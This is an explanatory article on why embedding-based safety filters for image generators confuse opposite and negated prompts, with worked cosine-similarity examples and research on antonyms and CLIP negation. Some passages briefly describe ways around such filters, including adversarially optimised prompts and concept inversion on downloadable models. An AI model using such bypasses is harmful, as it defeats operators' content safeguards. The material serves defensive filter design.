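# Opposite terms and concept inversion in embedding-based safety filters for image generators

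## Image generators, prompt filters and embeddings

A text-to-image system consists of a model that draws an image from a written prompt and the checks around that model. Many of these models learned from huge collections of internet pictures and captions with little filtering, so they can draw things their operators don't want to show anyone. Operators therefore choose a set of prohibited concepts, such as violence, nudity or a film studio's characters, and put filters around the model to catch them. Some filters convert the prompt or the finished picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and do the same with the name of each prohibited concept. They then block any prompt or picture whose embedding is too close to that of a prohibited concept. The weakness of this method is that embeddings tend to reflect a text's subject, which is the same whether the text is about violence or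 its absence.

### From prompt to picture

A harmless prompt such as "a peaceful crowd in a city square" first goes to a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word, a prompt or an image, and the generator works from those numbers rather than from the words. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the generator is a diffusion model. Training adds random noise to pictures over many steps, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, while the prompt's embedding steers each step towards a peaceful crowd in a city square. Stable Diffusion, a well-known open generator, does this on a compressed form of the picture to save computation, and a decoder expands the result at the end.

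An operator can use a prompt filter, which checks the prompt before the system makes an image, and an image filter, which checks the finished image before the user sees it. A prompt filter takes less compute because, as *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) points out, a blocked prompt never reaches the diffusion model. An image filter runs only after a full generation, but it can catch unsafe images that come from harmless-looking prompts. When Stable Diffusion's image filter flags an image, the user gets a replacement image. The peaceful crowd should pass both filters.

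Another approach, concept removal, changes the generator so that it no longer draws a given concept. Das and colleagues object that this kind of retraining trades success at removal against the quality of everything else the model draws. A filter avoids that trade-off because it leaves the generator unchanged, but it has a similar drawback, since users lose out whenever it blocks a harmless request.

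Not every current system has a separate encoder and generator. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the company built image generation into its general-purpose model GPT-4o, whereas its earlier DALL·E 3 models were a separate series. Some open models still keep the encoder and generator separate. One is Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, a generator with 32 billion parameters that anyone may download under a non-commercial licence. The sample code in its model card fetches the prompt's embedding from a separate text encoder and passes it to the generator. A filter that measures closeness can use that existing embedding, but with an all-in-one model it will probably need an encoder of its own.

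### Embeddings, CLIP and cosine similarity

The most common encoder in this field is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training). It is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Suppose a training batch holds 1,000 pictures with their captions. For each picture, training computes the similarity to all 1,000 captions, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity to the picture's own caption relative to the other 999. Repeating this over a vast collection puts words and pictures into a shared space. A filter can then compare a finished picture directly with the word "violence", so its builder doesn't need a collection of violent pictures to train it. Das and colleagues give two reasons for building a filter on CLIP: it covers a very broad range of concepts, and many generators already use it, so the filter and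 the generator encode similar information.

Training compares the scores of competing captions, and only the differences between those scores matter. The procedure first divides each score by a constant called the temperature, which Das and colleagues set to 1/100 by default. At that setting, a caption that scores just 0.01 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. A very small difference in raw scores can therefore be decisive in training, but a filter that compares one raw score with a fixed threshold does not magnify such differences.

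The score in question is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For vectors *a* and *b*,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which means: multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (unrelated, in the usual reading) and −1 for vectors that point in exactly opposite directions. Length drops out, so (4, 1) and (8, 2) have a similarity of 1.

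A simplified encoder might produce only two numbers. The first measures how much a text is about a crowd in a public place, and the second is positive for violence and negative for peace. With invented values, "a violent crowd" could be encoded as (4, 1) and "a peaceful crowd" as (4, −1). The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. Multiplying the matching entries gives 16 and −1, which add up to 15. Both vectors have length √17, so dividing 15 by the product of the lengths gives a cosine similarity of 15/17, or about 0.88.

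The two prompts don't score −1, because they are opposite in one number but identical in the other, which is larger. The vector that scores −1 against "a violent crowd" is (−4, −1), which would have to represent a text that is both peaceful and the reverse of a crowd. Dictionary opposites (antonyms), such as "peaceful" and "violent", contrast on only one attribute.

Published filters can be easy to misread when compared, because some papers state their rule in cosine distance, usually 1 minus the similarity, which reverses the inequality. Liu and colleagues, for instance, let a prompt through only if its distance from every listed concept is at or above the threshold.

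### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is a word list, where the system refuses any prompt that contains a forbidden word. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that two commercial image services, Midjourney and Leonardo.ai, appeared to work this way, and noted that users can get around the list by rephrasing. A word list takes little compute and never confuses opposites, because "peaceful" and "violent" are different strings of letters. But it can't handle negation. If "violent" is on the list, the system also refuses "a crowd with no violent behaviour".

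Some filters compare prompts with a list of prohibited concepts by embedding rather than by spelling. The operator stores one embedding for each concept, computes its similarity to the embedding of the incoming prompt, and blocks the prompt if any score passes a threshold. This can catch synonyms that nobody thought to list. Adding a concept takes one more phrase and no retraining, and the check needs little extra computation because the stored embeddings don't change and the prompt has to go through a text encoder anyway. With CLIP, the same comparison works on finished pictures, and outside researchers think Stable Diffusion's filter works this way. Long prompts are harder to check because words unrelated to a prohibited concept also affect the whole prompt's embedding. Liu and colleagues observe that in "a man gets murdered", only the last word has anything to do with murder. They therefore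 train an extra layer to pick out the relevant words instead of comparing the encoder's output directly.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of safe and unsafe content. Das and colleagues describe one, Unsafe Diffusion, that takes CLIP's embedding of an image and checks separately for nudity, violence, and disturbing, hateful or political content. They rank it as the best filter before their own. It uses the same embeddings as a similarity check, but learns which combination of their numbers best separates the safe and unsafe examples instead of measuring the distance to a word. It may therefore separate violence from peace where distance alone fails. However, it needs labelled examples and is inflexible once trained. Liu and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to block the name of a newly elected US president, which requires retraining a classifier but only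 adding one line to a list.

The last option is to ask a large language model whether the prompt breaks a policy. The model processes the whole sentence, including words such as "no" and "without", so it looks the least likely of the four checks to block the peaceful crowd prompt. In 2024 Liu and colleagues objected that this might require an unsustainable amount of computation. They also noted that attackers can optimise a text against the image generator's encoder so that it looks innocuous but carries prohibited content, and a language model may then approve it. The first objection is now weaker, at least for a large company, because OpenAI runs checks of this type in its image product. The second still looks sound in principle, because the language model and the generator process the prompt through different networks, and an attacker can search for prompts that the two interpret differently.

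### What developers report

Of three developers of current image generators, OpenAI discloses the most. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes policy checks by a large language model before generation, followed by a "safety reasoning model", trained on images as well as text, that monitors all inputs to the generator and the finished image. The card doesn't mention comparing embeddings. When OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to break its own policies, the system displayed an unsafe image for 1.09% of them with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for the previous generation (neither difference is statistically significant). OpenAI gives no figure for harmless prompts that the checks wrongly block. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for a newer version, Images 2.6. Black Forest Labs ships FLUX.2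 [dev] with filters for sexual and copyright-infringing content at both input and output, and its licence obliges users to run filters or review images by hand. On its hosted service, the company combines its own filters with others from suppliers that include Hive and Microsoft, and its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) adds that these cover hate, violence and gore, and self-harm. The company doesn't explain in either document how any of the filters reaches a decision. Google DeepMind discloses even less. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) mention only "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". These documents don't establish whether Google DeepMind or Black Forest Labs compares embeddings in production, and the lack of any mention in OpenAI's card doesn't quite rule it out there either.

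### Two meanings of "inversion"

"Inversion" refers to two different things in this field, and a builder who confuses them will defend the wrong part of the system. One is meaning reversal, in which a writer changes a text to mean its opposite. Replacing "violent" with "peaceful", or putting "no" in front, does this, often with little change in the text's embedding. It takes no special skill, and most people who do it have a harmless aim, such as getting a picture of a peaceful crowd.

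Concept inversion uses example images, rather than opposite terms, to recover a concept that a developer has removed from an image generator. After the removal, the concept's name no longer produces it, but someone can use the images to find an embedding that does. This works because the removal may have cut the link between the name and the picture while leaving the model able to draw the picture. Das and colleagues describe one such attack, CCE, which requires a change to the text encoder's vocabulary. A customer of a hosted service can't make that change, since (as they note elsewhere) a real-world attacker directly controls only the text of the prompt. The risk is therefore mostly to models that people can download. A prompt filter is little help there, because the prompt needn't contain any ordinary word for the concept. An image filter can still check the picture, unless the person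 running the model has switched it off.

### What closeness can miss

Meaning reversal is the one that causes problems for a similarity filter in ordinary use, as the two-number encoder shows. If the operator wants to block violence and has listed "a violent crowd", at (4, 1), the harmless prompt "a peaceful crowd" scores 0.88 against it. The prompt "a knife fight in a kitchen", which is violent but hardly about crowds, is at (1, 1). It scores 5 divided by (√17 × √2), or about 0.86, so the prohibited prompt scores lower than the harmless one.

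A threshold of 0.85 blocks both the peaceful crowd and the knife fight, 0.90 lets both through, and 0.87 blocks only the peaceful crowd. No threshold gets both right, so every choice adds to the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that a filter blocks) or the false negative rate (the share of prohibited inputs that it lets through).

The embeddings still contain the difference, since the second number is 1 for both violent prompts and −1 for the peaceful one. A rule that used only that number would sort all three correctly. Cosine similarity obscures the difference by combining it with everything else the prompts have in common. A real encoder may or may not separate violence from peace in a form this easy to find. If it does, a better comparison can fix the filter; otherwise, the operator needs a different encoder or a check that doesn't rely on embeddings.

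## Why opposite words lie close together, and how to measure it

The two-number encoder kept subject and violence apart because someone designed it that way. Real encoders learn their numbers from large collections of text, in a way that tends to put opposites close together. Early ones relied on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists proposed in the 1950s and which says that words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. If it holds, a program can work out that "sofa" and "couch" mean nearly the same thing just by recording which words appear around each. But "hot" and "cold" also appear around the same words, since people use both to describe the temperature of the same things.

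### Hot and cold in a table

Suppose a program counts how often each of three adjectives appears near five other words, with these invented results:

| | water | weather | drink | desert | snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| cold | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| scorching | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each row can serve as an embedding with five entries. Multiplying the matching entries for "hot" and "cold" gives 56 + 42 + 25 + 0 + 0 = 123. The rows have lengths √134 and √132, so the cosine similarity is 123/133, or 0.92. The same calculation for "hot" and "scorching" gives 41 divided by (√134 × √26), or 0.69. The near-synonym scores lower than the opposite, partly because people rarely describe drinks as "scorching."

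The table still records the difference between "hot" and "cold". Using only the last two columns, their similarity is 0, while that of "hot" and "scorching" is 1. But the counts in those columns are small, so the other three largely determine the overall similarity. A real table has thousands of columns, and the ones that separate opposites are not labeled.

Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used kinds of word vector, condense this sort of information into a few hundred numbers per word, and opposites stay close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows that the five words nearest to "expensive" in GloVe include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (Ali, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the word nearest to "large" is "small".

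### Evidence from linguistics

Linguists noticed this long before anyone built a filter. *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model* (Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum, 2013) reviews two seemingly conflicting findings by Charles and Miller from 1991. One is that pairs such as "big" and "little" appear in the same sentence more often than chance would predict in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English. Justeson and Katz reported similar results the same year. Phrases like "either big or little" are one reason, and they make the problem worse because two words in one sentence share the rest of that sentence as context.

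Charles and Miller also blanked out words in sentences and asked people which member of a pair belonged in which gap. People mixed up synonyms but rarely antonyms, although Charles and Miller had expected antonyms to cause confusion because a noun that can be described as "strong" can usually be described as "weak" too. The contexts of antonyms must therefore differ in some way that readers can detect.

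Standard similarity measures don't reliably separate antonyms from synonyms. Scheible and colleagues report that Mohammad and colleagues ran one such measure in 2013 on strongly contrasting antonyms, synonyms and random pairs. Antonyms and synonyms both scored above the random pairs, and antonyms scored higher on average than synonyms, as in the table above. Scheible and colleagues suspected that the measures were using the wrong contexts. They expected nouns to help little, because a man can be happy or unhappy, but thought verbs might help, because an unhappy man cries and a happy man smiles. They tested the idea on 97 antonym pairs and 97 synonym pairs of German adjectives, and their best model classified 70.6% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. So the contexts contain some of the information needed to tell antonyms from synonyms.

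### Similarity scores in older and newer encoders

*Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) measures how well skip-gram, one of word2vec's training methods, separates antonyms from synonyms. The test uses 1,050 antonym pairs and 1,050 synonym pairs in English. Its measure is the AUC, which here means the chance that a random synonym pair has a higher cosine similarity than a random antonym pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Skip-gram scored 0.64 for adjectives, 0.66 for nouns and 0.65 for verbs.

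A decade of larger models doesn't seem to have fixed this. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, studied word2vec, GloVe, the single-word vectors of BERT (a 2018 language model), and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, using word pairs from a large collection compiled by researchers in Stuttgart. Luisto also shuffled the words within the antonym set and within the synonym set to get random pairs with the same vocabulary. In the plots of cosine similarity, the antonyms and synonyms look much alike, and so do the two shuffled sets. But Luisto gives no AUC or other measure of overlap, so the newer encoders may do somewhat better than skip-gram even if the plots don't make it obvious.

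Something similar happens inside language models that generate text. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared word pairs at the input, middle and final layers of three models, Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, the cosine similarities of synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the input, but not at the middle or final layer. In GPT-2 and Llama, the similarities converged towards 1 whatever the relation between the words, though a slight difference reappeared at Llama's final layer.

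Scores like these don't show whether the vectors still contain the contrast, as the last two columns of the table do, or whether training has discarded it. If it has been discarded, someone has to put it back from a source such as a dictionary.

### Adding the contrast from dictionaries

Researchers who thought the contrast was missing set about adding it. Mrkšić and colleagues' method, counter-fitting, starts from finished word vectors and shifts them to reduce a total cost. If *d* is the cosine distance between two words, the cost is the sum of

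- max(0, 1 − *d*) for every listed antonym pair,
- *d* for every listed synonym pair, and
- max(0, *d* after − *d* before) for every pair of words that started out close together.

Since 1 − *d* is the cosine similarity, "hot" and "cold" in the table would add 0.92 to the cost. They would add nothing once they were at right angles, so the method doesn't push opposites to point in opposite directions. The synonym cost pulls listed synonyms together, and the last cost discourages original neighbours from drifting apart, which preserves most of the information the vectors had captured from text.

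Mrkšić and colleagues gave all three parts of the objective equal weight and used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. A run took under two minutes on a laptop. They then compared cosine similarities with SimLex-999, 999 word pairs that people had rated for similarity rather than association. The rank correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set of vectors. For comparison, an individual annotator's ratings correlate with the combined ratings at 0.78 on average. Adding only the antonyms from WordNet, a database of English word relations, raised GloVe's correlation to 0.52, so the opposites account for much of the gain.

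Counter-fitting also has a small effect on pairs outside the lists. Mrkšić and colleagues looked at 17 pairs whose similarity was badly wrong in the stronger vectors. Counter-fitting corrected eight, including five that were on neither list. One of those five was "violent" and "angry", which had been too far apart.

Attract-Repel, a successor to counter-fitting, makes more selective changes. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes how the method compares each listed pair with other words. It moves synonyms together only if another word lies closer to one of them than they lie to each other, and moves antonyms apart only if another word lies further away. It also keeps each vector close to its original position, whereas counter-fitting preserves the distances between neighbours.

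Nguyen and colleagues change the training itself. For a word *w* and a context word *c*, ordinary skip-gram training tries to maximise

#(*w*, *c*) log σ(cos(*w*, *c*)) + *k* #(*w*) *P*(*c*) log σ(−cos(*w*, *c*))

added up over all words and contexts. Here # stands for a count, *P*(*c*) is how common the context word is, *k* is the number of random contexts drawn for comparison (15 in their experiments), and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. The first term rewards similarity between a word and the contexts it really appears in, and the second penalises similarity to random ones. Neither term involves meaning. Nguyen and colleagues add a further quantity for each *w* and *c*:

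(average similarity of *w* to its synonyms that occur with *c*) − (average similarity of *w* to its antonyms that occur with *c*)

The printed formula averages over antonyms both times, which must be a mistake, since the two parts would cancel. During training, the added quantity rewards keeping a word near its synonyms and away from its antonyms in each context. Their related scheme weights the columns of a co-occurrence table. "Conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal", so it gets a high weight for "formal", while "issue" occurs with both and gets a weight near zero. In the table above, this would give the desert and snow columns more weight than the water and drink columns.

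With 363,309 synonym pairs and 38,423 antonym pairs as extra training data, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 for adjectives and from 0.65 to 0.81 for verbs, but only from 0.66 to 0.72 for nouns. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many of the test pairs were also in the training lists, so memorisation may explain part of the improvement.

Both methods depend on good lists of opposites, which are scarce outside English and for specialist vocabulary. They are also hard to apply to prompt filters, because they adjust a fixed table with one vector per word, while a text encoder computes a new embedding for every prompt. A filter's builder would have to retrain the encoder or add a layer after it.

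### Recovering the contrast from the vectors

Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, argue that word vectors already contain information that distinguishes synonyms from antonyms. They found that the similarity scores of synonym pairs and antonym pairs overlap heavily in four sets of word vectors. They then trained a small network, the contrasting map, to turn each word's vector into a shorter one. Each training example consists of a word, one of its synonyms and one of its antonyms, and training moves the word's new vector closer to the synonym's than to the antonym's. The original vectors don't change, and the map receives only one word's vector at a time, so it can succeed on new words only if their original vectors contain some information about the contrast.

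Samenko and colleagues tested the map on 14,788 word pairs whose words never appeared in training. A classifier was right for 65% to 73% of the pairs with the raw vectors, depending on the set, and for 75% to 88% with the mapped vectors. They don't give the proportion of synonyms in the test set, so these figures are hard to compare with guessing, but the gain from the map is clear. Some of the remaining errors come from the labels (the test set lists "mother" and "father" as synonyms), though the map also left "ceiling" and "floor" close together.

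Keeping the training and test words separate matters a great deal. Ali and colleagues built a similar system, Distiller, which reached F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.89 with GloVe vectors. (F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the system finds.) A simpler classifier on the same vectors scored only 0.63 to 0.66. But when Ali and colleagues replaced GloVe with random vectors, which contain no information about meaning, Distiller still scored 0.70 to 0.77. It could use prefixes such as "un-", and the standard split of this dataset lets the same word appear in both training and test pairs, so the system can learn that a particular word usually belongs to an antonym pair. The evidence for hidden contrast is therefore the gap between the GloVe and random-vector scores, which is real but much smaller than one would expect from the GloVe scores alone.

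Luisto ran classifiers on both the standard split and one with no shared words. A small neural network using word2vec was right 81% of the time on the standard split but only 65% on the stricter one. With text-embedding-3-large, accuracy fell only from 91% to 85%, so the newer encoder seems to retain much more of the contrast, even though the antonym and synonym plots look alike. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, stayed near 50% for every encoder, but this is weak evidence that the encoders lack the contrast. Luisto's method uses the difference between two words' vectors, and swapping the words reverses that difference without changing whether they are opposites, so a straight boundary had little chance of working.

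Luisto got even higher accuracy, up to 97%, by first using UMAP to flatten all the differences onto a plane, where they form a swirl. As Luisto points out, this requires the whole test set at once. A filter that has to judge prompts as they arrive therefore can't use it.

Diera and Scherp's results look like the strongest evidence for hidden contrast. After finding that cosine similarity was nearly useless, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers, to sort word pairs into synonyms, antonyms, two kinds of category relation, and unrelated words. At the best layer of Llama, it identified 98% of antonyms and 74% of synonyms, and no word appeared in both the training and test sets. Switching off 256 of 32,768 internal features made the probe stop recognising 62% of the antonym pairs, so the information is fairly concentrated. But the probe's accuracy,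 averaged over layers, dropped by 25 percentage points when the two words appeared in a sentence pattern that wasn't in its training data.

In this experiment, Diera and Scherp put both words into one sentence, such as "A and B are connected", so Llama could compare them while processing it. In a similarity filter, the encoder processes the prohibited concept and the prompt separately. The experiment therefore shows that Llama can recognise opposites when it processes both words together, but it doesn't establish that each word's own embedding contains enough information to do so. The results with single-word vectors are better evidence on that question.

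Those results suggest that embeddings partly capture the contrast between opposites, and that how well they do so depends on the encoder. Nobody has recovered the contrast without labelled examples, so builders need a list of opposites whichever side is right, though a learned map can extend to words that aren't on the list. Luisto quotes a hypothesis that different pairs of opposites differ along different dimensions, which would make a general detector of opposites hard to build. A filter's task may be easier than the one in these studies, because an operator who wants to block violence only needs to tell violent from peaceful, not hot from cold.

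A stricter similarity cutoff does not reliably separate synonyms from opposites. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, built a network of Turkish synonyms from 15 million terms and report that raising the similarity threshold often failed to keep opposites out. They trained a classifier to label each pair as synonyms, antonyms or members of the same category, and its macro-F1 (the average F1 over the three labels) was 0.90. For roughly $65, a language model generated about 98% of their 843,000 labelled pairs, so the score could partly reflect agreement with the language model's mistakes.

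### Measuring an encoder

A builder can check an encoder with a few hundred word pairs. The list should include antonyms and synonyms from the filter's own subject, such as "violent" and "peaceful" or "violent" and "brutal", plus enough general vocabulary to reach that number. Doubtful pairs are best left out. Scheible and colleagues kept only pairs that people had rated at least 5 out of 6 as antonyms or synonyms. Words with several meanings are also a problem, and accounted for 76% of the 50 errors that Ali and colleagues examined. It makes sense to form the random pairs as Luisto did, by shuffling the words already on the list, so that the groups don't differ in how common their words are.

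The random pairs are essential because a cosine similarity that would suggest a close relationship in one encoder may be ordinary in another. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) used 13 encoders to compute the similarity of every pair among about 80,000 English words (fewer for word2vec and GloVe), and the distributions differed considerably. Random pairs scored higher in OpenAI's older ADA-002 and in Llama than in word2vec or GloVe.

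The next step is to encode each word separately, with the same settings that the filter will use, and compare the cosine similarities of the three groups. Here is an invented result for 100 pairs of each kind:

| Cosine similarity | Antonyms | Synonyms | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| 0.8 and above | 5 | 10 | 0 |

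The overlap of two groups is the sum of the smaller number in each row. Antonyms and synonyms overlap by 5 + 15 + 35 + 30 + 5 = 90%, and antonyms and random pairs by only 30%. The overlap depends on how wide the rows are, so it helps to report the AUC too. Counting ties within a row as half, a synonym pair scores higher than an antonym pair 56% of the time (an AUC of 0.56), and an antonym pair scores higher than a random pair 92% of the time. This encoder is good for detecting that two words concern the same subject but nearly useless for telling synonyms from antonyms. An AUC below 0.5 for synonyms against antonyms would mean that opposites tend to score higher, as Mohammad and colleagues found.

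An AUC from a small sample can be misleading. With 100 synonym pairs and 100 antonym pairs, an encoder that couldn't distinguish the two at all would still get an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 most of the time, so 0.56 is no evidence that an encoder can tell them apart. With 300 pairs of each, the range narrows to about 0.45 to 0.55. The range will be wider if the same words recur in many pairs.

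If cosine similarity does badly, a second test can show whether the embeddings lack the contrast or contain it in a form that cosine similarity misses. The builder trains a small classifier on the same embeddings to separate antonyms from synonyms, with no word appearing in both the training and test pairs, then repeats this with random vectors. The test needs more pairs than the first, probably thousands, but Tosun and colleagues found that they needn't cost much. If the real embeddings do clearly better than the random vectors, they contain the contrast. If they don't, the builder should try another encoder before spending time on thresholds. A good result for single words may still not hold for whole prompts, where the opposite is one word among many.

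## How text encoders represent opposite and negated prompts

A whole prompt gives an encoder more information than a single word does, including word order and small words such as "no", but the part that reverses the meaning is also easier to lose. "A crowd with violent behaviour" and "a crowd with no violent behaviour" differ by one word, and the encoder must represent each in a single embedding. Researchers who test whole sentences tend to reverse them with a negation, probably because a program can add "not" to almost any sentence, whereas antonyms need a dictionary. Their results therefore apply more directly to "no violence" than to "peaceful".

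### Negated sentences in general text encoders

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested popular sentence encoders from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families. In one example, a headline said that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity. Human raters gave the headline and a paraphrase of it a similarity of 0.96 out of 1, but eight of the nine encoders gave the headline a higher cosine similarity to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. The widest gap was between 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

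The average case is less bad. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether the original first sentence was closer to its negation or to the other sentence. For paraphrases (pairs rated above 0.8), the other sentence was closer 77% of the time. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, which are roughly equivalent but differ in some important detail, the negation was closer 52% of the time. For pairs rated below 0.2, the negation was closer 99% of the time, which is reasonable because a negated sentence is about the same subject as the original.

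These encoders place a negation about as close to the original text as a loose paraphrase. A similarity filter with a threshold low enough to catch loose paraphrases of a prohibited concept will therefore also catch many denials of it. The encoders were fairly small (at most 560 million parameters), so larger ones may do better.

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, propose a test that needs no human ratings. It inserts either "not" or an article such as "the" at a random place in a sentence and measures how similar the altered sentence is to the original. "Not" should change the embedding more than an article, which should barely change it. Plotting the two sets of similarities gives the Concept Separation Curves, and the area they share gives an overlap score between 0 and 1.

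GroNLP, a Dutch encoder, did well on short descriptions of job skills. The overlap was 0.02, and negated sentences were further from the originals than sentences with an extra article. FastText, an older method, got this order wrong and placed the negated sentences closer. The overlap can be small even when the order is wrong, so a builder who uses this test should also check the order of the curves. With MPNet, some sentences that had only gained an article scored near −1 against the original. Keuren and colleagues conclude that MPNet is very sensitive to changes in word position, but the result is odd enough that the test should be repeated before anyone rejects the encoder because of it.

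The test is also easier to pass than Cao's, because it only requires "not" to move an embedding further than "the" does. An encoder could pass while still placing a negated sentence closer to the original than it places a paraphrase. Inserting words at random also makes many sentences ungrammatical, which may itself move the embedding. Keuren and colleagues ran a check with negations that were more grammatical, but only in English.

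### The argument that CLIP cannot represent negation

CLIP's embeddings have the further job of matching images. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no space of this kind can match images to basic descriptions and also handle negation, however good its training. They start with a simplified world of *M* concepts that don't overlap, such as chairs and penguins. Every embedding has length 1, and cosine similarity is the only way to compare two of them. An ideal space must match each image to its own concept, and for negation it must meet three more conditions:

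- "x" is less similar to "not x" than any other text is.
- An image of x is less similar to "not x" than to any other text.
- "Not x" and "not y" are more similar to each other than "x" and "y" are.

The last condition is there because "not chair" and "not penguin" are both true of every other concept, while nothing is both a chair and a penguin.

The proof first represents the *M* concepts as vectors. The concepts are all equally distinct, so every pair should have the same similarity, which is −1/(*M* − 1) when the vectors are spread out evenly. With five concepts, that is −0.25. Vectors spread out this way add up to zero.

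Next comes "not x", which should be similar to images of every other concept and dissimilar to images of x. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector *n* that maximises

(the sum of *n* · *v* over every other concept *v*) − *n* · *x*

This equals *n* · (the sum of all the concepts) − 2(*n* · *x*). The concepts sum to zero, so only −2(*n* · *x*) remains. It is largest when *n* = −*x*, so the best vector for "not x" points directly away from x.

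The contradiction appears when a second concept is negated. Reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so (−*x*) · (−*y*) = *x* · *y*. With five concepts, "not chair" and "not penguin" have a similarity of −0.25, the same as "chair" and "penguin", and the third condition fails. "Not chair" is closer to "penguin", at +0.25, than to "not penguin".

The algebra works, but it rests on several assumptions. The concepts must be evenly spaced, and the text and image of a concept must share one vector. Above all, "not x" must be the vector that maximises that particular expression, which none of the three conditions requires. Suppose that the space has one more direction, *c*, at right angles to all five concepts, and that every negated text leans towards it. If "not x" is −0.6*x* + 0.8*c*, which also has length 1, the similarities become:

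| Pair | "not x" = −*x* | "not x" = −0.6*x* + 0.8*c* |
|---|---|---|
| "x" and "not x" | −1 | −0.6 |
| "y" and "not x" | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| "x" and "y" | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| "not x" and "not y" | −0.25 | 0.55 |

The right-hand column meets all three conditions. The extra direction also fits, because *M* evenly spaced concepts take up only *M* − 1 dimensions and the proof allows for at least *M*. So the proof rules out one natural way to represent negation, but not every way. The expression does not select the second vector because that vector is slightly less similar to the other concepts (0.15 instead of 0.25).

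A stricter requirement, that "not chair" score near 1 with every image that has no chair, is impossible to meet. It follows from reading "not chair" literally, which Kang and colleagues mention but don't insist on. With five concepts, the other four vectors add up to −*x*, where *x* is the vector for the excluded concept, so no unit vector can have an average similarity above 0.25 with them. An image filter therefore can't rely on every harmless picture scoring highly against "no violence".

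Kang and colleagues make a related argument about which adjective belongs to which noun. If an attribute adds the same vector to any object, and a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' embeddings, then "a violent crowd and a peaceful dog" has the same embedding as "a peaceful crowd and a violent dog". Real encoders may not follow this model exactly, but two versions of CLIP scored 20% and 22% on a test of this kind with coloured shapes, where guessing gives 25%.

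### Evidence that CLIP does encode negation

In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP's text encoder represents negation internally. They took 4,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and had a language model negate each one. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the original captions from the negated ones using the text encoder's internal values. At layer 4, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on test captions in all three CLIP models they tried.

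A 99% score is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier only had to detect that a caption contained a negation. A list of words such as "no" and "without" could do much of that. The classifier didn't have to work out what the negation applied to. That matters in a filter because "a battle with no survivors" contains a negation and is still violent. A filter also normally compares the encoder's final output, not layer 4.

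In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the encoder's final embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for a range of everyday objects. The difference was 31% as long as the embedding itself and pointed in a similar direction for different objects (an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with about 0 for random directions). When they ranked images by this difference alone, an image without the object came above one with it 70% of the time. So "not" shifts the embedding consistently and in roughly the right direction.

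Even so, the same encoder mostly fails to represent negation. It ranks images in almost the same order for "a X" and "no X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X", an image without X ranked above an image with X only 11% of the time, much less often than chance.

Both results can hold because the score against "not dog" is the score against "dog" plus the effect of the shift. On average, the shift lowered the scores of images that contained the object by 0.017 and raised those of other images by 0.008. In an invented example, a photo of a dog scores 0.26 against "dog" and a photo of an empty street scores 0.18. With the average shifts, they score 0.243 and 0.188 against "not dog", so the dog photo still scores higher. If the shift were four times as strong, the scores would be 0.192 and 0.212, and the street photo would score higher.

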